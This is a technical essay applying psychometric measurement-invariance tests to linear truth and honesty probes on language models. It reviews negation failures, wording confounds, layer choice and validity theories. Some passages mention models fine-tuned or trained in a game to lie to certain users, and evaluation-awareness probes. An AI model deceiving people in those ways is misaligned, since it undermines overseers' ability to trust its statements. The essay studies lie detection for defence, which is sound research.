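The ordinary multiple-group test assumes that each group contains different people. Probe studies usually use the same propositions in every condition, and a proposition that scores oddly in English may well score oddly in French. Researchers therefore need the repeated-measures form of the test, which psychologists use when they give the same people a questionnaire twice. The researcher fits one model to all the scores, with a separate η for each condition. The model allows the two ηs to correlate, and also the residuals of the same probe in the two conditions. The researcher then constrains the loadings and intercepts to be equal across conditions, as before. For a permutation test, the researcher should swap the condition labels within each proposition, not across propositions.

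Ignoring the matching between conditions can hide a real shift. If the same 400 propositions are scored in both conditions, the noise might have a standard deviation of 1 in each condition and a correlation of 0.8 between them, while the intercept differs by 0.1. An analysis that treats the conditions as independent has a standard error of √(2/400) = 0.071, so the difference is only 1.4 standard errors. The matched analysis has a standard error of √(2 × 0.2/400) = 0.032, so the same difference is 3.2 standard errors.

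*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* includes a matched comparison of this kind for 30 personas. For each persona, the researchers scored the same 14,400 statements in the original model and in a version fine-tuned to play the persona. They scored both models with two probes, one trained on the original model and one retrained on the fine-tuned version. Paired t-tests treated each persona as one observation. Changing the model lowered the average score by 0.320, and retraining the probe lowered it by 0.395. Yet for the Darwin persona, the two probes ranked the statements almost identically, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. If the other personas are similar, retraining the probe mostly changed the level of the scores and barely changed their order.

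Scores should also come from statements not used to train the probe. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and a linear probe with that many weights can almost always separate a thousand statements perfectly, even if their labels are random. Scores on the training statements therefore exaggerate the loading in the training condition. A fixed probe trained on English statements will then seem to lose sensitivity in French, when it was never that sensitive to new statements in English. Every wording and translation of a proposition should go on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the French test set would contain propositions used to train the probe in English.

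Choosing the layer can also inflate results. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect violations of written rules. They used separate data to find the direction, choose the layer, set the threshold and test the result. Even so, random directions had an average AUROC of 0.71 when the layer was chosen in the same way from 17 candidates. In published set-ups for truthfulness and sentiment, random directions scored between 0.50 and 0.65 under the same procedure. Picking the best layer for English and then testing the probe in French therefore biases the comparison in favour of English.

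### Matching probe results to levels of invariance

The correspondence proposed here is new and is not an established convention in either field.

| Level | Result with probes |
| --- | --- |
| Configural | A probe refitted in each condition separates true from false held-out statements |
| Metric | The direction is shared: a fixed probe also shows the same gap between true and false statements in each condition |
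| Scalar | The threshold is shared: the fixed probe also gives true statements the same average in each condition, and likewise false ones |

Refitting a probe in each condition is a weak test of invariance, since it requires only that some direction in each condition separates the labels. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks transfer poorly and point in nearly perpendicular directions. Under the proposed correspondence, tasks on which refitted probes succeed could pass at the configural level and fail at the metric level. The secret-bit game is a clear example. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on the stated-bit version scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

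Metric invariance requires a shared direction and an equally strong response along it. Because λ = w·v, the loading depends on the length of v as well as its angle to w. Rotating v 60 degrees away from the probe halves the loading, and so does halving the length of v. If the noise is the same in all directions, refitting can recover from the rotation but not from the shrinkage. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) rightly measures the angle and the relative magnitude separately. A cosine between two probe directions measures only the angle, and only between the fitted weights.

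Refitted probes can also suggest a change in the model that a fixed probe doesn't show. Another experiment with the secret-bit game tested final-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B under 14 system prompts. Probes refitted on each prompt's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the same prompt's rival trials, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly. The refitted results alone would have suggested that this prompt reversed the model's representation of the bit. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe.

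### A worked example

Let a probe's score be

s = τ + λη + ε

where η is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and ε is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model knows all the facts. The probe reads any score above 0 as "true". Two scores from the same condition differ by 2λ on average if one statement is true and the other false, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of √2. So

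AUROC = Φ(2λ/√2) = Φ(√2 λ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The share of true statements that the probe misreads is Φ(−(τ + λ)), and the share of false statements is Φ(τ − λ).

| Condition | λ | τ | AUROC | True statements misread | False statements misread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2 | 0 | 0.998 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Lower intercept | 2 | −1.5 | 0.998 | 31% | 0.02% |
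| Weaker loading | 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 | 31% | 31% |
| Reversed loading | −2 | 0 | 0.002 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The intercept τ doesn't appear in the formula for AUROC, so AUROC within a condition cannot detect an intercept shift of any size.

This could be a serious problem for an honesty evaluation. Suppose a model makes 1,000 true statements in English and 1,000 in French, believes all of them, and is flagged for lying whenever the probe classifies one as false. With the original parameters in English and the lower intercept in French, the evaluation would flag about 23 statements in English and 309 in French, even though the model is equally honest in both languages and the probe's AUROC is 0.998 in each. Pooling equal numbers of statements from the two languages would barely reveal the problem, since the pooled AUROC is still 0.989.

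True statements alone can't distinguish the lower intercept from the weaker loading either, because the probe misreads 31 percent of them in both cases. The error rates on false statements do differ. Noise can also vary between conditions. If λ is 2 and τ is 0 but the noise has a standard deviation of 2, AUROC is 0.92 and the probe misreads 16 percent of true statements and 16 percent of false ones. The loading and intercept are unchanged, so this condition meets scalar invariance and fails only strict invariance.

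Something like the reversed loading occurs in real probes. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0.

Sadhu and colleagues' rule-violation probes had nearly the same AUROC within and across domains, but their false-alarm rates changed when a threshold was carried from one domain to another. Across all 380 ordered pairs of 20 regulatory domains, the average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. A threshold set to give 5 percent false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7 percent in the others, and more than 26 percent in about one pair in twenty. If the noise were normal with equal spread, going from 5 to 26 percent would take an intercept shift of about one standard deviation. Sadhu and colleagues found that the spread is unequal, so the intercept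 may not account for all of the drift.

Researchers commonly centre their data, which can hide such shifts. Marks and Tegmark do this and use probes with no b term. Subtracting each condition's own average activation removes any difference in intercepts before the test. Centring is reasonable for finding directions, but a monitor that scores one statement at a time has no such average for a new condition. Centring can also create a shift. If 80 percent of the statements in the original condition of the worked example were true, the average score would be 1.2. Subtracting it would leave true statements with an average of 0.8, and the probe would misclassify 21 percent of them. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the uncentred averages for true and false statements in each condition alongside the AUROC.

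### The closest published analyses

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a factor-analytic invariance test or DIF test of probe scores. Psychometric work on language models mostly analyses their answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compare models with people on personality questionnaires, and *AI Cartography* (2026) fits factor models to benchmark results.

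The nearest equivalent for probes is Noël's study of evaluation awareness, which uses generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that divides the variance in a set of scores among its sources. Here the sources are the models, the prompts and the test items. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of announcing ordinary use, built a probe direction from each of the 36 pairs, and scored four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the pair. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance.

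With k prompt pairs and n blocks of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw is the variance that arises because different prompts favour different models, σ²_mi is the same for items, and σ²_res is the remainder. With a single prompt pair, Eρ² was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. The structure of the analysis matters as well. Treating the 36 pairs as independent, although they share twelve framings, gave a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, compared with 0.257 when Noël accounted for the crossing.

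A large σ²_mw means that the prompts rank the models differently, which is evidence against invariance in the many-models design. It doesn't show whether the difference comes from loadings or intercepts. Following earlier studies, Noël analysed the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 in any layer. This score discards intercept shifts and treats a reversed probe as a good one. The estimates also come from only four models in one family. In two other families, reliability with a single prompt pair was still far below the conventional 0.80, but the exact values differed.

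## Arguments over what a failed test means

A truth probe trained on textbook sentences may give lower scores to the same facts when they appear as forum posts. If the probe's weights and bias are fixed, the difference must come from the model's activations. But any change in the text changes the activations, so the lower scores don't necessarily show that the model's beliefs changed.

### Four explanations for a shift in scores

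The probe may have learned a correlate of truth, such as how familiar a sentence is to the model. To distinguish this explanation from others, a researcher can compare true statements that people rarely make with false ones that many people repeat, all written in textbook style. A probe that tracks familiarity will give the popular falsehoods higher scores even without a change in wording.

Alternatively, the model's own state may have changed, perhaps because it gives claims less credence when they come from a forum. If so, other signs of belief should change too. The researcher can put the post in the prompt, ask a neutral question about the fact and see whether the model's answer becomes less certain. The probe should stay fixed for this comparison, because refitting can itself create differences, as it did in the secret-bit game.

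A failed test is easier to interpret when researchers have checked the models' beliefs separately. *Did you lie?* describes 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe, with the beliefs verified in the reasoning that the models write before answering. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A change of belief therefore poorly explains the drop. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that are readable there.

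A third possibility is that the probe measures different constructs in the two conditions. On textbook sentences, it may pick up what the model takes to be true, but on forum posts it may pick up what the author takes to be true. Unlike a familiarity probe, this one measured the right thing in its original condition. Posts on which the author and the model disagree can test this explanation. If the score follows the author while the model's neutral answers stay the same, the construct has changed. The problem is acute in role play. To study it, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from models playing anti-factual personas.

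Finally, the statements may not be equivalent. "Everest is the highest mountain" is true, but "Everest is the tallest mountain" is arguably false, because Mauna Kea is taller when measured from its base on the sea floor. Errors like this usually affect only some statements. They also affect probes on other models, and the shift disappears once someone corrects the statements.

| Explanation | Consequence for an honesty evaluation |
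| --- | --- |
| Correlate of truth | The scores are suspect in both conditions |
| Changed model state | The probe works, and the difference is a finding |
| Different constructs | The scores are usable only in the original condition |
| Faulty items | The researcher should correct the items and repeat the test |

A failed test can have more than one explanation at once, but evidence can make some of them less likely. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that an honesty direction trained on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in its own domain but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions. The paraphrases ranged from swapped synonyms to translation into another language and back. If faulty paraphrases had caused the drop, back-translation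 should have lowered the AUROC more than synonyms did, but for any given model the AUROCs differed by less than 0.02 between the kinds of paraphrase. A synonym is also unlikely to change what a model believes. The most likely explanation is that the direction depends on some feature of how the training questions were phrased, although the result doesn't identify that feature.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to unseen TruthfulQA questions and concludes that its probe detects correctness, not style. However, each paraphrase is just the original answer with a phrase such as "Simply put" added in front. The experiment shows that the probe doesn't depend on these opening words, but it can't rule out that the probe depends on the wording of the answer itself.

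### Why accuracy and coherence cannot identify belief

Correlates are hard to rule out because, as Herrmann and Levinstein argue, the settled facts in usable datasets share other properties besides truth. If every true statement in a dataset is also easy to verify online, then "true" and "true and easy to verify online" give every statement the same label. A training method that uses only the activations and these labels will produce the same probe for both properties, and the probe will be equally accurate on both. Adding more statements of the same kind won't distinguish them. The two properties can differ on open questions, such as whether string theory is correct, but nobody can supply labels for those questions, which are also the ones where a reading of the model's beliefs would be most useful.

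A probe can pass every test of logical coherence without tracking what is true in our world. In a hypothetical world exactly like ours except that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the laws of logic still hold, so either a statement or its negation is true, but never both. A probe for "true in that world" would therefore pass the coherence tests but be wrong about where the tower is.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a version of this for contrast-consistent search, a method that trains probes without truth labels. The method turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and trains a probe whose outputs for them, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise

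[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, coded as 1 or 0. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, so it is optimal even if h is unrelated to truth.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Probes trained without labels on the activations of Chinchilla-70B classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance, and many of them separated the two words perfectly. In a subtler experiment, the prompt described a character's general leanings without giving the character's verdict on any particular text. Almost half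 of the contrast-consistent probes learned the character's opinion on the affected topic, and these differed from the others only in their random starting values.

Labels help only if they separate the properties a probe might be tracking, and the labels on ally trials in the secret-bit game don't. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that learned the game with different training settings. A truth probe trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials had an AUROC of 0.056 in the version that always lied to rivals, and 0.815 in the version that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit.

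None of this proves that probes fail to track belief. Researchers can rule out a rival property by finding statements where it differs from truth, and an invariance test does this for any property that varies between the tested conditions. For example, a probe for "true and phrased like an encyclopedia" will fail when the phrasing changes. But a probe for "true and accepted by scientists" can pass in any wording or language, because scientists accept the same facts in French as in English. This is one reason why Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the model use the representation.

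### Is variation across wordings a matter of reliability?

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* reserves measurement invariance for comparisons between groups, such as people and language models, or two different models. It treats differences between prompt variants within one model as reliability and stability issues. This division makes sense because a single model is not a population, and if researchers don't care about a particular wording, its effect is measurement error, which they can reduce by averaging over several wordings.

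A change of wording can alter what a question measures. GPT-4 failed a test about social blunders when researchers asked directly whether a character had known something, but passed when they asked whether it was more likely that the character had known or had not. The direct question also measured the model's willingness to commit to an answer without certainty, so averaging scores across the two formats would mix two constructs.

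The workflow allows for some of this. Under it, a substantial change in results when the answer options are relabelled from letters to numbers is taken to mean that the instrument is measuring features of the prompt. According to a note, comparisons between systematically varied sets of prompts may require invariance after all.

Noël uses reliability theory but concludes that a probe direction depends more on its prompt than on the concept the prompt names. In the evaluation-awareness directions, 27.3 percent of the variance was common to all framings, 39.9 percent was specific to how the prompt announced an evaluation, and 31.5 percent was specific to how it announced ordinary use. Averaging over many framings would isolate the common part, but that part might not be evaluation awareness. Word counts alone separated the two classes of test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions built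 with scrambled labels, which carried no information about evaluation, reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores for four models.

Whether reliability is enough depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Suppose each wording adds its own constant to every score, and these constants have a standard deviation of 1.5 across wordings. A researcher who wants one overall score can average over nine randomly chosen wordings, which reduces the error to 1.5/√9 = 0.5. A researcher who compares a model's honesty under two particular system prompts cannot average over wordings. The difference between the two prompts' constants has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1, and scoring more statements does not reduce it. Honesty evaluations often compare particular conditions like these, and such comparisons need invariance.

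### The objection that even people fail the tests

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, call it "trivial and irrelevant" to judge language models by factor analysis and measurement invariance. They study models that play human characters and fill in personality questionnaires. Such questionnaires often fail invariance tests across human cultures, and Bai and colleagues think simulated personalities differ more from human ones than human cultures differ from each other. They conclude that the simulations are bound to fail the tests, so a failure can't show whether the simulations are improving.

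Human data do often fail these tests. Scalar invariance held in only about a quarter of the tests that Maassen and colleagues ran, but that is enough to show that failure isn't inevitable. Failures are also informative. Bai and colleagues cite a study of 12 countries in which full invariance was hard to reach but partial adjustments still allowed meaningful comparisons, and a questionnaire that reached only configural invariance across cultures, which gives no basis for comparing average scores. If people and models both fail a test, the sensible conclusion is that comparisons are doubtful for both.

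Their complaint about tracking progress applies to pass-or-fail verdicts, not to estimates of the size of the bias. If retraining a probe reduced its intercept shift between English and French from 1.5 to 0.3, both versions would probably fail a significance test with thousands of statements, but the retrained probe would be much less biased.

The analogy with human populations is also weak for probes. People in two countries differ in language, upbringing and much else, whereas researchers testing a probe can change a single word and keep the model and the proposition the same. A failure after such a small change has fewer possible causes, so it can't be excused by citing the difficulties of cross-cultural psychology.

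### Does a belief have to survive rewording?

Some accounts define belief so that it can't change with the wording of a question. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, define a model's credence over classes of prompts and answers that have the same meaning. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" fall into one class, so the credence in "Canberra" is by definition the same for both. An estimate that differs between them can't be a faithful estimate of that credence. Matta and colleagues use the definition as a standard for testing real models, without assuming that those models have such credences.

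Herrmann and Levinstein note that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis treated coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs to a person. They take the milder view that the more coherent a representation is, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. They point out that human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

These views differ on a model whose answers and probe scores both change when someone rephrases a question. If invariance is a strict condition on belief, the model has no belief on the matter, so an honesty evaluation has nothing to compare its assertion with. If invariance comes in degrees, the model has an unstable belief, and evaluators can still check whether its assertion matches what it believes under that phrasing. The graded view seems more useful, since the strict one would also rule out many human beliefs, but it requires evaluators to decide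 how much instability they will accept. On either view, evaluators also need an independent judgement that the two phrasings mean the same thing.

A paraphrase failure may come from the model itself, though the strict definition encourages researchers to blame the measuring method every time. One of the methods Matta and colleagues test asks a question 16 times and takes the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. That share changed by an average of 0.163 between paraphrases. They classify this as a failure of the estimate, but the model may really have been answering the two paraphrases differently.

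### Validity as causation and validity as a network

Theories of validity also affect how to interpret a failed test. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the main theories. Denny Borsboom holds that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observations. On their view, a test is valid if its scores show the relations the network predicts. For a belief probe, the network might predict that scores rise when the model reads good evidence for a claim, agree with the model's answers to neutral questions, and depend little on sentence length.

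Borsboom's definition requires the attribute to cause variation in the scores, but it allows other causes too. For example, in Klein's second score for restaurant reviews, T + 0.5N, praise of the service (T) raises the score, but so does praise of the food (N). Invariance also requires that the condition not affect the score except through the construct.

On Cronbach and Meehl's network account, invariance also requires the expected relations to hold to the same degree in every condition. Suppose that a probe's scores correlate with neutral answers at 0.8 in English but at 0.1 in French. On Borsboom's account, the probe may be measuring the same attribute badly in French. On the network account, the French scores may instead express a different construct, because the network of expected relations also establishes what a measure means, as *ALIGNS* (2025) summarises Cronbach and Meehl's proposal.

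Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess an attribute such as reasoning, and because research on models' inner workings has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours. Borsboom objects that networks rarely single out one construct. This is the underdetermination problem again, because "accepted by scientists" has almost the same relations to other measures as "true". Freiesleben replies that researchers can give a language model far more tests than they could give a person, and so build a much richer network. A richer network would eliminate more alternatives, but it can't separate properties that coincide on everything researchers can test.

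Probe researchers often look for causal evidence by steering, or editing activations along the probe's direction. Steering tests whether the representation affects the model's output, whereas Borsboom's criterion concerns whether the belief affects the probe's score. The two tests can give different results. In one experiment with the secret-bit game, the researcher steered an instructed Gemma-2-9B model with two directions and counted how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. Steering with a direction trained on ally trials alone moved that rate between 0.161 and 0.929. A direction trained on both ally and rival trials was better at reading the true bit, but moved the rate only between 0.365 and 0.524. A researcher could test Borsboom's criterion more directly by giving the model evidence that changes its belief and checking whether the probe's score changes accordingly.

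### Why an invariant score can still be invalid

A probe that outputs 3 for every statement satisfies the definition of measurement invariance because the distribution of its scores doesn't depend on the condition, even though they don't depend on the construct.

Less extreme versions of this occur in practice. When Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen model to state its confidence as a number, the number changed by an average of only 0.025 between paraphrases, compared with 0.163 for repeated sampling. But most of the stated values were close to 1, and they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.559 compared with 0.825 for sampling. An invariance test therefore needs to be accompanied by evidence that the score changes when the construct does.

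Even a score that is invariant and responsive may measure the wrong construct. A probe for "accepted by scientists" could have the same loading and intercept in every language and prompt format. An honesty evaluation based on it would flag a model as lying whenever it sincerely disagreed with scientists, and would miss a model that repeated the accepted view without believing it.

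## Experiments that apply a fixed probe to reworded statements

Adding the word "not" is the best-studied rewording in research on truth probes. It reverses the truth of a sentence, so it isn't a paraphrase, but judging the new sentence requires no new facts. The fact that the Earth orbits the sun is enough to reject "The Earth doesn't orbit the sun". Truth labels therefore remain a reasonable stand-in for a model's beliefs, provided that the model processes negation correctly.

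### The failure on negated statements

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on Facebook's language model OPT-6.7b, using 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth to check whether it generalized to a new subject. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on LLaMA-30b and added negated statements, which the original datasets hardly contained. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50 percent accurate.

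| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with other negations in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

On statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77 percent to 43–56 percent, and with other negations in the training data it was 57–63 percent.

Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so an intercept shift alone could lower it to about 50 percent, for example by making the probe classify every negated sentence as false. But an intercept shift can't push accuracy below 50 percent on a balanced test set. As long as true statements tend to score higher than false ones, at least as many true statements as false ones will score above any threshold. An accuracy of 37 percent therefore points to a reversed loading. In the normal model of the earlier worked example,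 82.1 percent corresponds to a loading of at least 0.92 noise standard deviations, and 37.3 percent to a loading of −0.32 or lower. The results for companies are closer to 50 percent, where a weak loading and a large intercept shift are hard to tell apart.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes probably hadn't found a representation of truth, since adding negations to the training data helped so little. That part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the training set contained only 550 negated statements, all about companies, alongside roughly 16,000 affirmative ones. A probe could misclassify every negated statement, about 3 percent of the total, and still fit the training labels well.

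Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes by contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that Farquhar and colleagues criticised, on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each kind were true. Accuracy was 55 percent. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". They had a very large intercept difference and a loading near zero, whereas the probes trained with labels had a reversed loading. Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the two kinds of sentence separately, which should have kept the probe from telling them apart. However, the probe had a hidden layer, so it could use differences other than the average activation.

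### One direction for truth and one for polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions in activation space. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statements are negated. A classifier built on this idea distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 percent accuracy.

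In symbols, let η be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The activation is then

h = m + ηt_G + ηpt_P + e

where t_G is the general truth direction, t_P is the polarity-dependent one, m is the midpoint for that kind of sentence, and e is noise. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative sentences has w = 2(t_G + t_P). Its loading on negated sentences is

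w·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

so the sign depends on which vector is longer. If t_P is longer, the probe reads negated sentences backwards. If the two are equally long, the loading is zero and AUROC is 0.5. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels t_P and leaves w = 2t_G. The loadings are then equal in both kinds of sentence if t_G and t_P are perpendicular, which is what metric invariance requires.

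The name "polarity direction" is slightly misleading, because t_P tracks the product ηp rather than simply the presence of "not". A detector of "not" would give all affirmative sentences the same score. The product ηp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because for sentences like these it depends only on whether the city is in the country.

Poulis and colleagues examined how the two directions change across a model's layers. They studied four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a separate linear probe at every layer for each of nine tasks. Six tasks concern cities: plain statements of location, negated statements, conjunctions of two statements, and three counting tasks, over two, five or six cities. The other three use equations with one, two or three operations. Each task has 1,000 to 2,000 examples, with 70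 percent used for training.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain city statements classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC stayed near zero until layer 10, then recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10 percent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 percent, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had analysed only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of the model's processing, not a general property of truth directions.

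These percentages allow a rough estimate of the loading. If the percentages are proportional to the squared lengths and the directions are perpendicular, the loading on negated sentences at layer 7 is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58 times the loading on affirmative ones. The probe's response to negated sentences would then be reversed and weaker. AUROC shows the reversal but can easily fail to show the weakening. For example, loadings of 4 noise standard deviations on affirmative sentences and −2.3 on negated ones give AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.0005, which both look like perfect separation.

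An AUROC near 0 is also a sign that the probe is measuring something very reliably. In these layers, it is probably measuring whether the city and the country match. The layer-7 probe would then keep the right sign for matching with and without the "not", and fail only as a measure of truth. The probe is almost perfect on affirmative sentences at both layer 7 and layer 16, so testing it on those alone would have given no reason to prefer layer 16.

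Harder tasks produced a different kind of failure. At layer 25, a probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counts over five, while a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. In the normal model, these values correspond to loadings of 0.12 and 0.65 noise standard deviations. Some information about the correct answer was therefore available, but the fixed probe picked up little of it. The refitted probes' performance began to drop at lists of three cities. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can check two cities one by one but has to count properly when there are three. They also note that the harder statements are longer, which could contribute to the failure.

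### Does the failure come from the model or the layer?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failure on negated statements to the language model. In eight Llama models, they trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and applied them to negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics for the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five for Llama-3.1-70B and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. In the stronger models, logistic regression, difference of means, a support vector machine and a small neural network performed about equally well. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that a simple probe can find the representation when it exists.

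Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a low bar. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a loading of only 0.09 noise standard deviations. If a probe's scores had nothing to do with truth, and the six topics were independent, the probe would succeed on four or more topics about a third of the time. It would succeed on all six less than 2 percent of the time, and fail on all six equally rarely. Success or failure on all six topics is therefore more informative than a mixed result.

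Bao and colleagues also used a single layer for each model, choosing layers 12 and 13 for the two Llama-3.1-8B models. According to Poulis and colleagues, t_G and t_P are about equally strong at layer 12, so the loading on negated sentences should be close to zero and might easily be positive for some topics and negative for others. Deeper in the same model, the probes trained on plain city statements worked well on negated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore pass the test, at least for cities, if the researcher uses a later layer. The two explanations are compatible if more capable models finish processing the "not" at an earlier relative depth. Repeating the experiment at every layer of all eight models would test whether they do.

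Bao and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On new statements about animals, these probes got AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So the probes weren't creating the distinction by themselves, but they could still have been detecting a correlate of truth.

### How much can wording alone predict?

A probe can seem to detect truth when the wording of the statements is enough to predict their labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with a floor, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the wording. For truth datasets, the classifier receives only counts of single words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters. Garg trains it on the same kind of statements as the probe and compares the two on the test statements.

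On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the floor was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, such as 46 percent for cities and 53 percent for companies. But it reached 99 percent for statements that one number is larger than another, and 97 percent for statements that one is smaller. A "larger than" statement that contains a phrase such as "than ninety", for example, is likely to be false. A probe trained and tested on these statements could reach almost perfect accuracy even if the language model encoded nothing about the size of numbers.

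Transfer between datasets is a better test, because clues learned from one set of sentences often don't help with another. Garg compared the floors with the accuracies Marks and Tegmark published for their difference-of-means probes.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Llama-2-13B probe | Llama-2-70B probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
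| Cities, with and without "not" | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, without "not" | Cities, with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The transfers to translations are good evidence that the probes use more than wording. Garg measures transfer as the share of the possible improvement over the floor that the probe achieves, which is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94 for the number comparisons. In these two cases, the training data contain both forms of the sentence ("larger" and "smaller", or with and without "not"), so the labels penalise a probe whose direction works for only one form. The loading on translations must be positive and fairly large. Accuracy depends on a threshold, but the intercept remains uncertain because Marks and Tegmark centre their data.

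The wording-only classifier's accuracy fell below 50 percent when the training data contained only one form. Swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the correct label but leaves the numbers the same, so a classifier that relies on the numbers gets everything wrong. The probe on Llama-2-13B did almost as badly, with an accuracy of 7 percent. A reversed loading can therefore arise without any representation of truth or polarity.

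Accuracy on negated cities fell as low as 0.35 because the classifier had memorised some pairs of city and country, and the negated dataset repeats every pair from the original one. On pairs it hadn't seen, it did no better than guessing. Keeping both wordings of each pair on the same side of the train-test split would have prevented this. Memorisation can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they left the affirmative science facts out of the training data and accuracy on the negated ones was still about 37 to 41 percent. It also doesn't fit the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where probes classified unseen affirmative sentences almost perfectly but failed on negated ones in the same layers.

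Probe accuracy on negated statements about cities was much lower for Llama-2-70B (0.37) than for Llama-2-13B (0.75). This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that truth directions become more consistent as models become more capable, although the difference could come from the layer Marks and Tegmark chose for each model.

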